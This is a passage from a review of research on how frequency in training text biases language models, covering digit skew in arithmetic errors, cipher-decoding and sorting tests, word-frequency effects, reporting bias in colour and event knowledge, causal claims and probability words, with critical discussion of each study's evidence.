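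Each task had more than 1,000 questions. Every digit from 0 to 9 was equally common in the correct answers, so a model that made no errors would use each digit 10% of the time.

All six models in the study, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were clearly too rare. The skew was stronger at the first digit where an incorrect answer departs from the correct one, and the distribution there came close to Benford's law. The researchers could measure this only in the four models whose tokenizers split numbers into single digits.

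Next, they looked for the source of the skew inside the models. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped at any particular layer. When a model was uncertain, the digit 1 gained most of its lead in the last few layers. The main contribution there came from feed-forward neurons, units that each push the output towards certain tokens. The team ranked all the tokens by how strongly each neuron promoted them and gave every digit a score:

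score for digit i = (sum of the ranks of all ten digits) / (rank of digit i)

A digit that a neuron promotes strongly has a low rank and therefore a high score. The digits' total scores across all neurons had a correlation of 0.949 with their frequencies in the corpus.

Finally, Shao and colleagues pruned the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, switching them off only while the model was producing digits. The table shows results for five of the sixteen combinations of model and task.

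| Model and task | Share of digit 1, before and after | Questions corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, functions | 16.3% → 11.2% | 1.36% | +0.23 |
| Mistral-7B, roots | 21.6% → 10.7% | 0.35% | −0.08 |
| Mistral-7B, sequences | 11.9% → 10.7% | 0.54% | −1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, equations | 15.9% → 14.1% | 5.05% | +0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B, equations | 11.0% → 11.0% | 2.14% | +0.29 |

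Pruning reduced the number of 1s, sometimes by half, but hardly changed accuracy. Mistral-7B got fewer than 1% of the roots right before and after pruning, so its surplus 1s were not the main reason it failed. With Qwen2.5-7B, pruning corrected 5.05% of the equations but raised accuracy by only 0.68 percentage points, so it must also have introduced errors in about 4.4% of the equations, roughly 13% of those the model had got right before. Any small disturbance will correct some answers and spoil others, so pruning randomly chosen neurons for comparison would help to show how many of the corrections came from removing the preference for 1.

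### How much of the digit bias comes from the corpus

The pruning experiment is the study's only intervention, and it changes neurons rather than training text. It shows that certain neurons increase the number of 1s and contribute to a few errors, but not how they came to do so. In the abstract, Shao and colleagues describe their results as causal evidence that digit bias in the corpus can carry over into behaviour. The evidence better fits their more cautious discussion of limitations, where they say they are not claiming a causal link between the corpus and the bias, and that establishing one would require controlled changes to training.

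In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to pick a number between 1 and 40. Switching off a single neuron raised the share of 17s among its answers from 2% to 77%. The neuron strongly affects the choice, but Huang and Liu do not explain how training produced the model's number preference.

The correlation of 0.949 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares only ten digits. Two lists that fall steadily will correlate strongly whatever their causes. For example, a countdown from 9 to 1 correlates with the percentages in Benford's law at 0.86. Only one of the six models, OLMo 2, was trained on the corpus whose digits the researchers counted, although other web corpora probably have similar digit frequencies.

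Another possible explanation is that calculation itself tends to produce small first digits. Of the 81 products in the multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9, 18 begin with 1 and only 3 begin with 9. Shao and colleagues balanced the digits in the correct answers but could not control those in the wrong ones. If a model makes a mistake at an early step and does the rest correctly, its wrong answer is still an ordinary result of that kind of calculation, so it is likely to begin with a small digit. This could produce some of the skew at the first wrong digit without any learned preference for 1.

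Copying errors are harder to explain this way. One model correctly reached −5240 = 524p, then wrote −5241 in the next line. Pruning removed the error. Another model, asked to double the last number in a list, used 1.81 instead of 8.26, and it generally did better when the last number was small. These errors are the study's best evidence of a real bias towards small digits. But Benford's law does not obviously explain an incorrect 1 at the end of a number, since it predicts a strong skew only for first digits. For second digits, the predicted shares range only from 12.0% for 0 to 8.5% for 9, and for later digits they are even closer to equal.

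Tokenisation alone probably isn't the cause, because the excess of small digits also appeared in the two models whose tokenizers group several digits together. Post-training is harder to rule out. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models for a random whole number and calculated the exact probability of each answer. The base version of OLMo 2 7B, trained on the corpus that Shao and colleagues counted, chose almost evenly among the numbers. A corpus full of small digits therefore does not make a base model favour small numbers in every task, though picking a random number is quite different from being unsure of a calculation.

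Some number preferences appear only after pretraining. When asked for a number up to 100, Ansari's base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as an even spread would predict, leaving aside the ends of the range. The tuned models chose them at most 12% as often as an even spread would predict, even though round numbers are very common in text. In other tasks, models strongly prefer round numbers. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that when several OpenAI models divided an investment without searching the web, between 89% and 100% of the percentages they suggested were multiples of 5. The overall frequency of each number in text cannot explain both results. Text about portfolios is full of round percentages, which might explain the second result, but the study did not count them.

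### Arithmetic in current models

Models that write out their working now easily solve the problems that GPT-J often answered incorrectly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of 97.7% to 99.6% on two-digit problems and lower accuracy on four- and six-digit problems. At 99.6% accuracy, the performance gap would be at most about 4 points, even if every error involved the rarest numbers.

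Small models still make many errors when they have to answer immediately. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems to solve without working or a calculator. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of the two-digit by two-digit problems right. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the full set right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance.

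This looks like imprecise calculation, because a model that simply fell back on a common number would not be expected to keep the tens digit correctly odd or even. The Llama and Gemma models did not show the pattern, perhaps because they were too inaccurate overall. Problems that required more carrying were harder, which is another reason why larger numbers cause more errors regardless of their frequency.

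Large models also make mistakes when the numbers are long enough. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits and to write only the answer. Most of the models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. There are 90 billion billion 20-digit numbers, so almost none of those tested can have appeared in a training corpus, and differences in their frequency cannot explain which sums went wrong.

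Two kinds of mistake accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model shifted one number sideways before adding. In the other, it carried a 1 when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when the column added up to 10. Tokenisation also affected accuracy. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes, and the model was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer errors when it could run code, because it usually calculated the sum with a short program.

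Under these explanations, frequency could still have an indirect effect. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that how precisely a model represents numbers explains a large part of its errors in elementary arithmetic. A model may well represent common numbers more precisely because it was trained on more examples of them, but the finding does not depend on this.

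Difficulty with long sums has not stopped AI from solving very hard mathematical problems. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, open since 1859. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. No corpus contained this proof, so Claude could not have found it by recalling common text. A model that can do this could still be slightly more accurate with common numbers when it calculates without writing anything down.

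Nobody appears to have repeated the test by Razeghi and colleagues on a current model. A review from August 2026, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, still relies on a 2023 finding that arithmetic accuracy follows the frequency of the numbers far more closely than the size of the model. In the Pythia results, however, the effect of frequency depended on model size, which suggests that the two should not be treated as separate influences. OLMo 3's open corpus would allow a new test. It would need problems that the model still often gets wrong, such as three-digit multiplication without written steps, and would have to compare common and rare numbers that are similar in size and require the same amount of carrying.

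## The pull towards likely answers and familiar tasks

Some sentences, like some numbers, are more likely than others to appear in text, and some tasks, such as putting a list in alphabetical order, appear far more often than their variants. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that this should affect a model's accuracy even when a rule determines the correct answer. Models are trained to predict text, and habits that help with prediction may get in the way when people use them to decode messages or sort lists. McCoy and colleagues compared this to back pain, which people get partly because they walk upright on a spine that evolved for four legs.

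They distinguish three kinds of probability:

- Task probability is how likely a random sample of text is to contain an example of the task.
- Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, whatever the question.
- Input probability is how likely the text that the model has to work on is.

They predict that accuracy falls with each of these. The prediction is about which questions are harder, so a model that sometimes gets an unlikely answer right does not refute it. A model that made errors equally often whether the correct answer was likely or unlikely would count against it.

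### How a likely wrong answer can win

The argument uses Bayes' rule. For a question with one correct and one wrong candidate answer, the rule gives

P(correct | question) / P(wrong | question) = fit × prior odds

fit = P(question | correct) / P(question | wrong)

prior odds = P(correct) / P(wrong)

The fit measures how strongly the working favours the correct answer. The prior odds compare the two answers simply as pieces of text.

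A message in a simple cipher with a known key has only one correct decoding, so a perfect decoder would find it however unlikely the sentence was as text. A model's decoding is less certain. Suppose it favours the correct sentence by 20 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 100 times likelier as text. The combined odds are 20 × 1/100 = 1/5, so the model favours the wrong sentence by 5 to 1. If better decoding favours the correct sentence by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are 10 to 1 for the correct sentence. If the model can't decode the message at all, its decoding favours no sentence over another, and it picks the one that is likeliest as text, whatever the message was.

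Task probability affects how well a model learns to match answers to questions. If the model has learned from only a few examples of a task, it matches them only roughly, so the prior odds of each answer can have more influence on its output.

The probability of the input cancels out of the equation because both candidates answer the same question. It can matter only indirectly, if a model handles familiar inputs better than strange ones. McCoy and colleagues expect input probability to matter in fewer cases than output probability, since neural networks can usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones. The exceptions are tasks that depend on the particular input having appeared in the training text, such as giving a named person's birthday.

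The argument is that a model should behave roughly as if it calculated a fit and prior odds, not that it actually does so. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes this as a computational-level analysis, which starts from the problem a system has to solve and does not specify the mechanism.

### Likely and unlikely answers

The main test uses a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People use rot-13 in online forums to hide spoilers, so it is fairly common on the web.

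McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They swapped some of the words for improbable ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and then shuffled the result ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). According to GPT-2, an older model, the three sets differed in probability as English but were about equally probable in code. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly and only 13% of the shuffled ones, although the procedure is the same for every letter. It showed the same tendency on other tasks:

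| GPT-4's task | Accuracy, likely answers | Accuracy, unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Joining first letters into a word | 76% | 67% |

Tokenisation seems unlikely to explain the pull towards likely answers, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words, and each improbable word had as many letters and tokens as the word it replaced.

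In a further test, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each news sentence to a similar-looking word that was grammatical but odd. One correct answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Both GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 produced the likelier sentence more often than the correct one. Random errors would rarely produce exactly that sentence, so this is good evidence for a pull towards likely text. With a rare shift of 10, GPT-4 often failed to recover the message at all, and some of its answers were well-known quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be", as Bayes' rule predicts when the fit is close to 1.

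A pull towards common words does not explain every error. When the correct answer was "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time", GPT-4 wrote "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time", even though "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". The instructions had mentioned ciphers, and this apparently influenced the wording of the answer.

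Rot-13 also allows a comparison of output and input probability. Encoding and decoding are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters and shifting by 13 twice restores the original. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences correctly and encoded only 21%. Only decoding produces English, so accuracy depended more on how likely the output was than on how likely the input was. Input probability had some effect on encoding, where accuracy fell to 11% on the shuffled sentences. It had no detectable effect on GPT-4's accuracy at reversing words, writing Pig Latin or forming acronyms.

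To separate a number's frequency from its size, McCoy and colleagues chose numbers up to 100 that were at least twice as common in a web corpus as their close neighbours. They asked the models to count lists of those lengths and of the neighbouring lengths. Accuracy was much higher for the common numbers, although the two groups had the same average size. This doesn't show that the models counted those lists better, because a model that is unsure and guesses 30 will be right when the list has 30 items and wrong when it has 29. Similar guessing could partly explain the surplus of small digits that Shao and colleagues found in wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

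### Common tasks and rare variants

To test the effect of task probability, McCoy and colleagues used C4, a public corpus of web pages, to estimate how common each shift is. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and forums use 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 would have no trouble with a shift of 2, so the difficulty of the calculation cannot explain the gap.

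Sorting gave a similar result. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on the first and 32% on the second. Sorting numbers provides a useful control, because mentions of descending order outnumber those of ascending order by only about 1.5 to 1. GPT-4 scored 80% on descending order and 82% on ascending order, so it could sort in reverse well enough when text about doing so was common. Reverse alphabetical order may still be harder in itself, because it requires going through the alphabet in an unfamiliar direction.

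McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. Most of the differences reappeared wherever a model did well enough for them to show. Claude 3 also handled some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but its accuracy was still highest for a shift of 13.

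A later experiment varied the shift and the text together. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4o 25 texts in English words and 25 in nonsense words. These are the shares it got exactly right without being shown an example:

| Task and text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding, nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
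| Encoding, English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding, nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how common words look in code. A pull towards likely answers would also explain the decoding results, since nonsense words are unlikely text. Encoding helps more in separating the two explanations, because the correct answer is a string of meaningless letters whether the input is English or nonsense. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o correctly encoded 16 of the 25 English texts but only one of the nonsense texts, which favours the memorisation explanation. The familiar shift gave no advantage in decoding nonsense words, so GPT-4o had apparently not learned a better procedure for that shift. But each percentage comes from only 25 texts, and the nonsense words may have split into more tokens than the English ones.

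All of this evidence is correlational, because McCoy and colleagues varied the questions but not the training. The corpora of their main models are not public. They also tested an early OLMo model, whose corpus is open, but it scored 0% on most tasks. The tested models had all gone through post-training, and the experiments did not separate its effect from that of pretraining. McCoy and colleagues add that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to output probability, even if it did not learn by predicting the next word.

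### Models that write out their working

If the Bayesian account is right, a model that works more carefully should be less drawn to likely but wrong answers, because its working strengthens the evidence for the correct one. Early reasoning models behaved this way. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely ones. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap remained. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning but reported its length, and o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was unlikely.

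In the first tests, o1-preview did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. Such high accuracy could hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was much better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also did better on shift ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, but only when the message was an unlikely sentence.

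McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why reasoning might not fully remove the pull towards likely answers. The model generates each step as text, so it can write a step that is likely but wrong. A model that weighs several lines of reasoning may also prefer one because its conclusion sounds plausible.

In *CipherBank*, a harder test, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) used nine ciphers to encrypt 262 texts on subjects such as identity documents and finances, and models had to work out the cipher from three examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 45.1%, ahead of o1 with 40.6% and DeepSeek-R1 with 25.9%. The models often replaced a word with a synonym, which letter-by-letter decoding would never produce, so they had evidently decoded part of the text and guessed the rest from its meaning.

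Li and colleagues then took the 40 most predictable texts and added noise to make guessing less useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59.2% to 25.1%, and the score of o1-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 24.3% to 5.8%. The noise may have caused some of that drop by making the texts longer or harder to decode. Many failures had nothing to do with likely words. DeepSeek-R1's score rose by 31.8 points when the researchers told it which cipher they had used, so it had often failed to identify the method.

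Scores also aren't always higher on more common tasks. Rot-13 is probably the most widely used of the nine ciphers, but o1 scored lower on it (60%) than on Atbash, which reverses the alphabet (79%), or the Polybius square, which turns letters into pairs of numbers (also 79%).

These models are about two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can decode. The two studies do suggest looking for any remaining effect in tasks hard enough that the model still makes errors.

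### Common and rare ways of asking

Input probability matters more when a question uses unusual words. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, propose a "Textual Frequency Law", which holds that the version in commoner words works better when two texts mean the same. They score a sentence of K words by the geometric mean of its word frequencies:

f(sentence) = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

A single rare word lowers the score a lot. For example, two words with frequencies of 100 and 1 score 10, whereas the arithmetic mean of their frequencies is 50.5.

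GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question from a school mathematics test ten times in common, simple words and ten times in rare, complex ones. The researchers kept the versions with the highest and lowest scores, and three annotators threw out any question whose meaning had changed. That left 738 of 1,319 questions. The researchers did the same with a common-sense test.

| Model | Mathematics, rare wording | Mathematics, common wording | Common sense, rare wording | Common sense, common wording |
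|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% | 70.4% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 88.8% | 75.3% | 77.0% |

The gain is about 8 points in mathematics and 2 in common sense. This is the difference between deliberately plain and deliberately ornate questions, so rewriting an ordinary question would probably help less. Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model got a mathematics question right in rare words, it also got it right in common words. This is surprising, since rewording usually makes a few right answers wrong as well as correcting others.

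The versions differed in more than frequency. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini asked for complexity as well as rarity, and a standard readability formula put the rare mathematics questions about two school grades higher. Lu and colleagues reply that readability and grammatical complexity correlate only weakly with frequency. Their best control uses translation out of English. Among 144 pairs of sentences with equally deep grammatical structure, the common version still scored 20.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, against 16.0 for the rare one. But BLEU may also favour common wording because a faithful translation of an ornate sentence is likely to use ornate words that the reference translation does not contain.

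### What survives when the words are rare

Grammar allows a finer test, because the same rule can apply to common and rare words. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) builds on BLiMP, an older test of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. *FreqBLiMP* has new pairs for all 67 of BLiMP's types of contrast, with 1,000 pairs per type at each of three levels of word frequency. The typical noun, verb or adjective is about 160 times as common at the highest level as at the lowest.

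Rare words made the sentences much less probable but hardly affected which one the models chose. Across seven base models with up to 72 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.6 points between the highest and lowest levels. The models could not have been relying much on familiar combinations of words, because at the lowest level, 86% of the closely linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object, did not occur in a large corpus of American English.

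The average is small, but the individual results vary widely. Accuracy held up well on agreement between words, as in "these dealerships" and "this dealerships". It even rose by 9 points on sentences where a noun in a relative clause could mislead the model about whether the verb should be singular or plural. White and Arase suggest that common words are more likely to mislead the model. In "the man bags", for example, "bags" could be a noun or a verb.

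Results were much worse for passives. One test contrasts verbs that can take an object with verbs that can't, as in "lauded by most laymen" and "toiled by most laymen". Average accuracy on it fell from 80% to 66%. A model that barely knows the word "dealerships" can still see its plural ending, but the spelling of "toil" doesn't show that the verb can't take an object. A model has to learn this separately for each verb, as it would an arbitrary fact.

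People had trouble with these sentences too. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs, most of them from types on which the models had declined. For those types, the share of pairs the speakers could not decide between rose from 16% to 33%, and their accuracy on the rest fell from 98% to 88%. When White and Arase kept only the pairs where at least two speakers chose the intended sentence, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points. So ambiguous or baffling sentences explain only part of the drop.

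### Word counts from outside the training corpus

Lu and colleagues took their word frequencies from wordfreq, a public package, rather than from the models' training text, and so did White and Arase. Like other substitutes for a secret corpus, wordfreq is probably good enough for broadly dividing words into common and rare. Every base model that White and Arase tested gave steadily lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words.

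Word counts from other corpora don't show how often a word appeared in a model's training data, however, and "rare" can be misleading at this scale. The typical word at White and Arase's lowest level occurs about once in 14 million words. At that rate, it would appear roughly 300,000 times in a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size used to pretrain OLMo 3. A model that misjudges such a verb was probably trained on many examples of it, but there may have been too few that show whether the verb takes an object, which a word count doesn't measure.

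The geometric mean that Lu and colleagues use also ignores word order. "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" gets the same score as its shuffled version, which McCoy and colleagues used as their least likely text. Evidence that common words help therefore doesn't show that likely sentences help, and the two effects could have different causes.

Lu and colleagues did change some training text, though only in fine-tuning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to translate from English into four languages, using either the common or the rare versions of the English sentences. Common wording led to higher BLEU scores for Kabuverdianu and Latvian, but lower scores for Kikuyu and Pangasinan. All the scores were below 6 out of 100. When the researchers also sorted the training sentences by frequency, in either order, common wording led to higher scores in all four languages.

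## Using plausibility in place of fact or logic

Language models tend to favor likely text, which does no harm when the likely answer is right. But people write about some events far out of proportion to how often they happen, so a model that has learned what is common in text can misjudge what is common in the world. A model can make a similar mistake in logic by accepting a conclusion that is true and familiar but doesn't follow from the premises.

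### Reporting bias

Writers tend to mention the unusual and leave out the obvious, which is called reporting bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) explains it with the example of breathing, which people do all day but writers rarely mention. Gordon and Van Durme drew attention to the problem in 2013, using phrase counts from large collections of text. News coverage has the same bias. Motorcycles crash far more often than planes, but a single airliner crash can get weeks of coverage, while most motorcycle crashes get little or none. A model that estimated risk from the number of mentions would greatly overestimate the danger of flying.

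Colour is easier to study than risk, because people mostly agree about the colours of everyday objects. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 everyday objects comes in each of 11 colours, and compared the ratings with phrase counts from Google Books and Wikipedia. "Green banana" was more than four times as common in Google Books as "yellow banana", presumably because readers already assume that a banana is yellow, whereas "green" indicates that it is unripe. Overall, colour words came before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as cars.

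For objects with one typical colour, picking the colour word that appeared most often with the object in Google Books gave the right answer 43.9% of the time. The language models that Paik and colleagues tested, all small by current standards, did no better, with best scores ranging from 34.3% for ALBERT to 42.9% for RoBERTa. Their colour predictions matched the text more closely than they matched people's ratings. Models trained on images as well as text showed less of this bias, but still showed some.

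*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models on the same objects. The table shows the results for Google's PaLM, with five solved examples in each prompt.

| Source of the answers | Correct colour | Correlation with people's ratings | Correlation with Google Books counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | 36.3% | 0.44 | 1 |
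| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 43.8% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 58.2% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 64.9% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Larger versions of PaLM gave answers closer to people's judgements and slightly further from the phrase counts. On objects with one typical colour, the largest version got 80.8% right. Liu and colleagues examined ten of its errors and found only one clear mistake, a claim that picnic baskets are red. The very large models therefore showed much less of the bias in this task.

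Without the solved examples, however, the largest PaLM got only 42.6% right overall, and its answers were closer to the phrase counts (0.66) than to people's ratings (0.46). The examples probably made it clear that the question was about typical objects, not likely wording. So the model had the right information but did not use it by default.

The results also do not show that the larger models went beyond their training text. The counts cover only colour words right next to an object's name. Liu and colleagues point out that a model may have learned the typical colour from longer passages, or learned what "most" implies. Neither colour study counted phrases in the models' own training corpora.

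Colour may also be an unusually easy case. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a paper on models that combine images with text, points out that colour words are common and keep their meaning across objects. "Black" occurs in 3.2% of the captions in LAION, a large collection of captioned images, and black shoes are about the same colour as a black horse. A model can therefore work out what a yellow banana looks like even if captions rarely mention one. Relations in time are harder to learn because "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam", and only about 0.2% of the data helps to teach them. On this argument, a larger model can make up for a missing word pair, such as "yellow banana", but not for a whole kind of information that people leave out.

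### Impossible and unlikely events

Events allow a finer test of plausibility judgements than colours do. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) paired each sentence with a version that swapped who did what to whom. In 128 pairs, the swap usually made the event impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129, it only made the event unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". A model passed if it gave the original sentence the higher probability, and people passed if they rated the original more plausible on average.

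| | Possible against impossible | Likely against unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| MPT, 30 billion parameters | 97% | 84% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 93% | 75% |
| Word association score | 66% | about chance |

The word association score is a version of pointwise mutual information (PMI) that measures how strongly a verb goes with a particular subject and object in a separate corpus. The models did much better than this score, so they had learned more about events than which pairs of words go together. But all five models in the study were worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones than at telling possible events from impossible ones. The gap averaged 18 points for the models and 5 for people.

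The comparison somewhat overstates human performance. Kauf and colleagues averaged the ratings of at least 18 people per sentence and excluded anyone who did not rate the impossible events clearly lower than the possible ones, so the perfect human score is unsurprising. The second kind of pair is harder for people too. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings of the two sentences in a pair differed by 0.78 on average for possible-impossible pairs, but by only 0.38 for the second kind.

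Reporting bias would help explain the models' weakness on unlikely events. Hardly anyone writes about laptops buying teachers, but people do write about children teaching adults, perhaps because it is unusual. A corpus would then show clearly which events are impossible but give a distorted picture of which are unlikely. Kauf and colleagues did not test this by counting events in training text; they used Google Books only to control for the frequency of individual words. Larger models did steadily better on the unlikely events, so even if the picture is distorted, they can learn more from it than smaller models do.

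### Causes and effects

For statements about causes, evidence comes from the models' own training corpora. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, studied two 7-billion-parameter models: an instruction-tuned OLMo, pretrained on Dolma, and BLOOM, pretrained on ROOTS. They asked whether each event in a pair causes the other, with questions such as "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" and "Does lung cancer cause smoking?" Most of the pairs came from ConceptNet and CauseNet, public collections of everyday and extracted facts.

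Causal statements are harder to count than numbers or colours. An exact search of Dolma found 13,652 occurrences of "smoking causes lung cancer" and 99 of the reverse, "lung cancer causes smoking". To catch rewordings of the reversed claim, the researchers also searched for "lung cancer", "causes" and "smoking" in that order within a short stretch of text, but this matched a passage explaining that the causes of lung cancer can include smoking. They also tried a program that compares meanings, but it gave the correct and reversed statements a similarity score of 0.99, where 1 means identical. They therefore relied mainly on exact phrases, and by that measure correct causal statements were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones.

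Feng and colleagues then grouped the questions by how often the correct statement occurred, and correlated each group's average accuracy with its count. A rank correlation depends only on whether groups with higher counts were more accurate, while a linear correlation also depends on how closely the results follow a straight line.

| Model and questions | Rank correlation with accuracy | Linear correlation with accuracy |
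|---|---|---|
| OLMo, ConceptNet | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| OLMo, CauseNet | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| BLOOM, ConceptNet | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| BLOOM, CauseNet | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Accuracy generally rose with the count, but not in proportion to it. The high rank correlations are based on a small number of group averages, which hide the variation between questions, so they do not show that a count predicts any single answer well. Familiarity is also a confound, because a model may have learned about smoking from warnings, obituaries and medical advice that never use the counted phrase.

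The researchers measured confidence as the share of "yes" answers when they asked a model about a correct cause several times. Confidence tended to fall as reversed statements became more common relative to correct ones. For OLMo on ConceptNet, the linear correlation was −0.98 but the rank correlation was only −0.4, which suggests that one group with an extreme value accounts for most of the linear correlation. Some reversed statements are also true. Stress and insomnia can each cause the other, so lower confidence about such a pair may be justified.

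To get round these problems, Feng and colleagues made up 100 causal relations between nonexistent things, with names such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", and inserted statements of them into 100,000 documents from Dolma. They then fine-tuned OLMo on versions in which each relation appeared 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. OLMo's accuracy rose with each increase. When they kept the correct statements at 1,000 appearances each and added up to 1,000 reversed or negated ones, OLMo's confidence in the correct direction fell.

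This is causal evidence that repetition strengthens a claim and contradiction weakens it, at least in fine-tuning. But "blaonge" and "goloneke" are invented terms, so the model had only the inserted statements to go on. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the model relies on the number of supporting and contradicting statements when it also knows something about the things involved. On one set of questions, OLMo did take account of other information. Its share of "yes" answers fell from 65% to 42% when the researchers added circumstances that would weaken the effect, such as light rain and good drains in a question about whether rain causes flooding.

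### Words for probability

If text makes rare events seem common, models might also assign too high a probability to words such as "unlikely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions of probability. They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

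The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people did for most of the others. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. People disagree about this word, with some placing it near zero and others near fifty, so few of them are close to the human average.

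The models' numbers were too high for "likely" and "probable" as well as for "unlikely" and "improbable". The shift was about 2 points larger for the negative words, a difference that Petridis and colleagues call suggestive, and it disappeared when they asked the models to explain their answers. A comparison of opposites points to a possible reason for the general shift. For a word w and its opposite w′, the researchers calculated

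D = average for w + average for w′ − 100

If people treated "unlikely" and "likely" as exact opposites, D would be zero, but it is −15 because the two averages add up to only 85. For the models, D is about −4, so they treated the words as near opposites around the midpoint, which the prompt had described as a coin flip. This alone would make both of their averages higher than people's. Reporting bias could contribute if writers tend to call an event unlikely when it has just happened, but the researchers did not count how writers use these words.

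### Believable conclusions

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this example of a valid argument that is hard to accept:

- All mammals walk.
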